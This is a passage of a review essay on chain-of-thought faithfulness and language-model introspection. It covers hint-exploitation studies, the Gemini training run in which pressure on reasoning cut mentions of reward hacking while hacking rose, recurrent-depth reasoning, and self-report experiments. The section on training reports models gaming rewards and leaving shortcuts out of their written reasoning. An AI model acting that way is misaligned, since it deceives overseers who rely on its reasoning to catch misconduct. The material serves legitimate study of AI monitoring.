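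METR's finding fits well with the results from Cox and colleagues, though the two groups used very different methods. Written reasoning can omit or misstate what caused the answer if the model didn't need the text to reach it. If the model did need it, the text has to contain the intermediate results in some form, though people may not always be able to read them.

### Training on what the model writes

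Training can change how much a model reveals about its reasoning. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct outcomes, chains of thought became somewhat more faithful before the improvement levelled off. In another part of the study, a model learned to exploit planted hints for reward but mentioned them in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time. Such training doesn't reward a model for mentioning the hint, just as nothing in Claude's training tied its explanation of addition to the way it adds.

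In one case Google has described, training seems to have discouraged openness. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's chain of thought. The passage concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that doesn't really do the task. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

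If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, and the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it fairly likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned, although the comparison is only one small run.

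A model under this kind of pressure can follow either of two rules, "don't take shortcuts" or "don't write about shortcuts". Developers would want the first, but this model moved towards the second. Anyone who read only its chains of thought would have concluded that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

Cheng also notes that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, follows instructions about its chain of thought better than any current model. A model with that ability might more easily learn to leave things out of its chain of thought, but the figures don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so.

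### Reasoning that never becomes text

METR's argument depends on how much a model can do without writing, and this may be changing. The Information reported on 1 September 2026, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that a technique called recurrent depth had improved OpenAI's new Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An ordinary model passes its activations through its layers once for each token. A model with recurrent depth passes them through some of the same layers several times, so it can do more work before it has to write anything.

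*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that today's models rely on written notes to carry intermediate results forward, and that people can read those notes too. The more a model can do in one step, the fewer notes it needs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

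Other outlets quickly took up the story. Chivers (2026) headlined a short account *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, a more definite claim than the original report justifies. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses “recurrent depth”?*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. However, a chain can be fully readable and still contain a smaller share of the reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

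None of these reports measures how much of Astra's reasoning happens outside the text, and all models do some of it there. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found a convenient cosine without writing down how. Researchers could use METR's method to measure this by giving Astra clues of increasing difficulty, forbidding it to write any reasoning, and finding the point at which it could no longer use them. If that point were much higher than for earlier models, Astra could use many more clues without leaving any trace in its chain of thought, and researchers would have to look for them in its activations.

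## Whether models can state the rule they apply

Chains of thought show what a model writes when nobody has asked it to describe itself. Researchers can also work out from a model's behaviour which rule it follows, then ask it to state that rule. A self-report is accurate if it matches what the model does, whatever the reason for the match. It is grounded if it also arises from the same internal cause as the behaviour it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because developers trained it to say so, and not because it has examined itself.

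### Sorting words by a simple rule

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) presents an early test called ArticulateRules. A model reads strings of five words, each labelled true or false by a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and then labels a new string. In a separate task, it reads similar examples and has to state the rule. The test has 29 types of rule, all easy to state in a sentence.

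Several rules usually fit the ordinary examples, so the researchers altered some strings to tell the rules apart. For instance, the model's label for a string containing "DOG" shows whether its rule about the word "dog" depends on case. The researchers accept that, as with quus, such tests can't exclude every rival rule, such as "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. They therefore counted a stated rule as correct if it closely predicted the model's labels on both ordinary and altered strings.

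On the three types of rule that each model handled best, GPT-3 labelled about 90% of the altered strings correctly but stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time. GPT-4 stated it correctly 72% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 until it labelled more than 90% of strings correctly for each of ten types of rule, but when asked to state the rule in its own words, it got none of 200 right. After training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten types.

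So a model can fit a rule very closely without being able to state it, much like Chomsky's native speakers. But GPT-3 may have learned something slightly different from the intended rule. When the researchers left out of its training the strings altered by adding formatting marks to words, it labelled those strings reliably for only three of the ten types. GPT-3 was also an old model without instruction tuning, which probably made it worse at explaining anything.

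GPT-4's success is also hard to interpret, because the labelled examples were in the prompt. It could have worked out the rule from them, as any reader could, without knowing how it had produced its own labels.

### A rule and its labels in one reply

Loo and colleagues compared GPT-4's stated rules with its behaviour in the task about "wudsy" objects. They told GPT-4 to infer the rule from labelled objects, state it, and then label new objects in the same reply. They turned each stated rule into a short program and checked whether it gave the same labels as GPT-4. The labels agreed 96.3% of the time for rules about an object's own features, and 95.5% of the time in a checked sample of a fifth of the rules that also compare objects with one another.

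The stated rules were often wrong for the task. By the end, GPT-4 stated a rule equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the simpler rules and none of the harder ones. When the true rule was "same colour as another object", GPT-4's version covered large circles, medium triangles and small circles that were not green. This version gave the right label for only 39% of the objects GPT-4 had already seen. So a model can correctly state the rule it is using even when that rule is wrong for the task.

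Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the agreement is that the rule and the labels come from a common representation. However, GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it may instead have read its own rule and applied it. When it had to state a rule, its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects fell from 98.7% to 93.4% for the simpler rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% for the harder ones. This gives some support to the second explanation, because it suggests that stating a rule changed how GPT-4 sorted the objects. The agreement is good evidence that GPT-4 applied the rule it had written, which models often fail to do, but weak evidence about how it sorts objects when it writes no rule.

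The link between stating a rule and acting on it looks weaker in *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games whose rules players have to discover. Across 48 combinations of model and task, it reports a rank correlation of 0.54 between how well models stated the rules and how efficiently they played. For people, the correlation was 0.85. Models may sometimes succeed by recalling examples they have seen, without forming a rule.

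### Preferences learned from choices alone

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) removed the examples from the prompt. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had hidden weights that set how much each attribute of an option counted for or against it.

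Suppose that Macbeth considers only two attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Size has a weight of −50 and ceiling height a weight of 100:

| | Size | Ceiling height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.8 | 0.3 | −40 + 30 = −10 |
| Flat B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −10 + 60 = 50 |

Macbeth chooses flat B. The training example contains the descriptions of the two flats and this choice, but never the weights.

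After training, the researchers recover the weights the model has learned by offering it new pairs of flats. If it picks the smaller of two flats with equally high ceilings, size has a negative weight. If it is undecided when one flat has 0.2 more size and 0.1 more ceiling height, then ceiling height counts twice as much as size. Logistic regression estimates all the weights together by finding the values of β that best predict the choices:

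log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁(size of A − size of B) + β₂(height of A − height of B)

In a new conversation, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute. If the estimates, converted back to the original scale, are −45 and 100, a reply of −30 and 80 would be fairly accurate, but a reply of 60 and 80 would have the wrong sign for size.

In the real experiment each character had five attributes, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100, and the models trained on 5,000 choices. The weights recovered from their later choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so both had largely learned the preferences. The researchers then trained the models to report weights correctly for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with those recovered from choices:

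| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without the preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, a model couldn't reliably guess them from common sense. Most people like big flats, but the random draw was just as likely to make Macbeth prefer small ones. The original models' reports show that such guesses helped little. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier answers, because each choice and each report was made in a separate conversation.

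A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²). Plunkett and colleagues report that the best figure for people on similar tasks is about 0.80. People apparently do much better when the possible causes are a few listed attributes than they did with the stockings.

Training in self-report also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because, without random weights, common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. The models might just have become better at expressing common sense as numbers between −100 and 100.

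### When accurate reports appear

The experiments on GPT-4o could not show where the reports came from inside the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the design with open models from the Qwen3 family. They kept each model's original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights spread through the layers. The adapter learned choices for 100 characters and got no training in self-report. The researchers saved copies of the largest model, with 32 billion weights, as training went on:

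| Correlation | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights recovered from choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights and weights recovered from choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues call the second correlation "faithfulness". It measures how accurately the model's reports match its choices, whatever the reason for the match. The model chose by the hidden weights fairly well long before it could report them, and it became able to report them without being rewarded for doing so.

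Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report accurately again. By the end, reports from the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters tended to contradict their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain. In a single run with the largest model's reasoning mode on, the early collapse in accuracy mostly disappeared. The model may have tried out a few choices in its written reasoning and used them to infer the weights it was applying.

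To find where the adapter stored the preferences, the researchers switched off its layers one after another, starting from either end. In the later checkpoint, choices and reports responded to this five or six layers closer to the input than in the earlier checkpoint, in a network of 64 layers, so the preferences had apparently moved towards the input. The researchers suggest that the model already has some mechanism for putting preferences into words, and that a preference has to be available early enough for this mechanism to use it, since one that first appears in a late layer can't affect earlier layers.

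They tested this idea on a 40-layer model that had not learned to report accurately when they trained all its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, while training only the later layers left the accuracy around zero or below. This is better evidence than the shift alone, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences and the reports changed as predicted.

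The pattern partly held in Google's Gemma 4 family. Only the model with 31 billion weights gave accurate reports, and the copy that did so relied on early layers. But the model's reports either improved together with its choices or stayed poor, so the long delay may be specific to Qwen3.

### Whether choices and reports share a cause

If a report is grounded, the parts of the adapter that matter for choosing should also matter for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was added to checkpoint 3000 and the other to checkpoint 1000. All of them chose well. The correlation between reports and choices was above 0.9 for the adapters on checkpoint 3000 and below 0.3 for those on checkpoint 1000.

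The researchers turned each adapter up gradually from nothing to full strength and estimated how much each part contributed to the output. This produced one list of contributions for choices, u, and one for reports, v. They compared the lists with

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, an adapter with three parts might have contributions of (3, 1, 0) to choices and (2, 1, 0) to reports, which gives 0.99. If the contributions to reports were (0, 1, 3) instead, the similarity would be 0.10.

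The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In the accurate reporters, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reports also relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49, which fits the idea that the preference appeared too late in the network to be reported.

These scores only estimate causes, so the researchers also switched on just the parts most important for one task and ran the other task. The models that reported accurately needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This is fairly good evidence that their reports were at least partly grounded, and the researchers found it without checking what the reports said.

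The score can't yet certify an individual model, because it varied so much among the accurate reporters that some scored in the same range as the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that describes itself correctly through some mechanism unrelated to its choices.

The score might also partly reflect other effects of the extra training, because every accurate reporter was built on the later checkpoint. Comparing characters within checkpoint 1000 avoids this problem, since the model reported some characters' weights more accurately than others. Across the 100 characters, similarity and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

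### Noticing an injected concept

Adapters change a model over many training steps. Lindsey instead changed the activations of Anthropic's models directly, using steering vectors for particular concepts. He made one by subtracting the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capitals. In the prompt, he told Claude that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one.

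When Lindsey injected a vector for all-capitals text into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Claude reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it wasn't inferring the injection from its own text. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that other details in their replies may be invented.

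Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. The researchers inserted the word "bread" out of place in Claude's reply, then asked Claude about it. Claude said it had been an accident. When they also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So Claude seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something, and researchers can make that judgment wrong by changing them.

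Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and doesn't come from reading the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. For example, a model steered to say "love" might answer "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything about itself. Lindsey's results are only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

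### Access from the inside

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must require both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that nobody could give the right answer from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own processing, such as "this answer was a guess". A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds some limit could be very accurate without second-order computation.

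Singh and colleagues re-examined one study in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. The original researchers had trained a probe on sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", classified by whether they described something unethical. The models then predicted the probe's labels from examples in the prompt. But a model could do this by judging the ethics of each sentence. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, its output no longer had an obvious meaning, and the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

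Another study asked models to predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier had no access to the conflict, but it did at least as well as the models. In both cases, the models' success doesn't show that they had any access to their own states beyond what the text provides.

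Lindsey's test does meet the first condition, because the injected vector isn't in the text. Singh and colleagues suspected that models were detecting something unusual, rather than a change to their activations. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but no vector is injected. They used open models because they had no access to Claude's activations.

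Models that could detect injections often also reported them when only the prompt had changed. Gemma 3 27B did so in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of the trials that had an injection. When Singh and colleagues offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. With one wording, and at its best settings, Llama 3.1 70B could partly distinguish them, answering "injection" in 40.2% of real injections and 17.3% of prompt manipulations.

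These results are a good reason to doubt that the models detect injections as such. They are weaker evidence against introspection in general, since a person can notice feeling jittery without knowing whether coffee is the cause. Singh and colleagues accept this point and claim only that the existing tests don't establish introspection. They add that even a model that passed their three-way test might lack second-order representations.

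The "yes" answers might also be accurate without depending on the state they describe. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, warn that an intervention can produce such reports. They first thought that Lindsey's test avoided this problem, but a reader objected that steering a model towards a concept might make it say "yes, I notice a thought" because that answer lets it mention the concept. Lindsey then invited the model to talk about any concept if it noticed nothing, and got similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

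### Looking for the mechanism

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injected concept leads to a report. The concept activates some features soon after the injection, and these suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". This makes it unlikely that the injection simply pushes the model towards saying "yes", though the researchers don't know whether the mechanism contributes to other kinds of self-report.

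In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed and injected a concept at one of ten positions. Three open models had to name the position or answer "none". On average they located between 44% and 66% of the injections, whereas guessing among the positions would locate 10%. These rates cover only concepts that the researchers selected because the models located them well. A small group of attention heads affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped to choose the position. Redirecting the later heads to a different position often changed the answer to that position.

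Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report is grounded and internal. They disagree partly about what "introspection" means, but the mechanism could be fairly simple either way. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. In an OLMo 3 model at an early stage of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1% of the time, no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

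The probe scored 37.2%, better than chance, even on a network with random weights. An injection therefore leaves an easily detectable trace before any training, and a model could learn to detect that trace without any wider access to its own processing. Rubin and colleagues didn't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. Their result still resembles the delay in the preference experiments, because the information was present well before the model could report it.

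### Stored knowledge or live monitoring

The hidden-preference results meet the first of the two conditions well. Singh and colleagues describe them as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, because the random weights and separate conversations prevent a model from guessing or reading its own choices. An outsider could still estimate the weights by giving the model many choices, as the researchers did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection by comparison with what a third party could find out using no more computation. By that standard, the question is whether anyone could learn the weights as reliably, and with as little computation, without asking the model for them.

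It is unclear whether the second condition is met. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model a fact, that Macbeth dislikes large flats, as well as a tendency to choose small ones. It could then report the fact without observing any decision. This is quite plausible because the model is prompted to imagine being a character, and it can have information about a character without having any about its own processing. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

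Atkinson and colleagues' findings count against one version of this explanation, in which the fact and the tendency are stored separately. In the models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting shared much more of the adapter. But this doesn't show that the models monitor their decisions as they make them. A model could look up the same stored preference once to choose a flat and again to describe the choice. Its report would then be based on the preference, even though it hadn't monitored the decision. Such a report may be all a user needs if the rule is stable.

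The difference would matter when a decision departs from the usual rule. Suppose a model has learned to prefer small flats when choosing for Macbeth, but a hint in the prompt makes it choose a large one. A model relying on stored knowledge would report its usual preference for small flats, whereas one that monitored the decision could report that the hint had outweighed that preference. Chains of thought often omit such hints, but they show what models mention without being asked, and a model might do better if asked directly how much each factor influenced its choice. The hidden-preference experiments measured only stable preferences, so they don't show which report a model would give.
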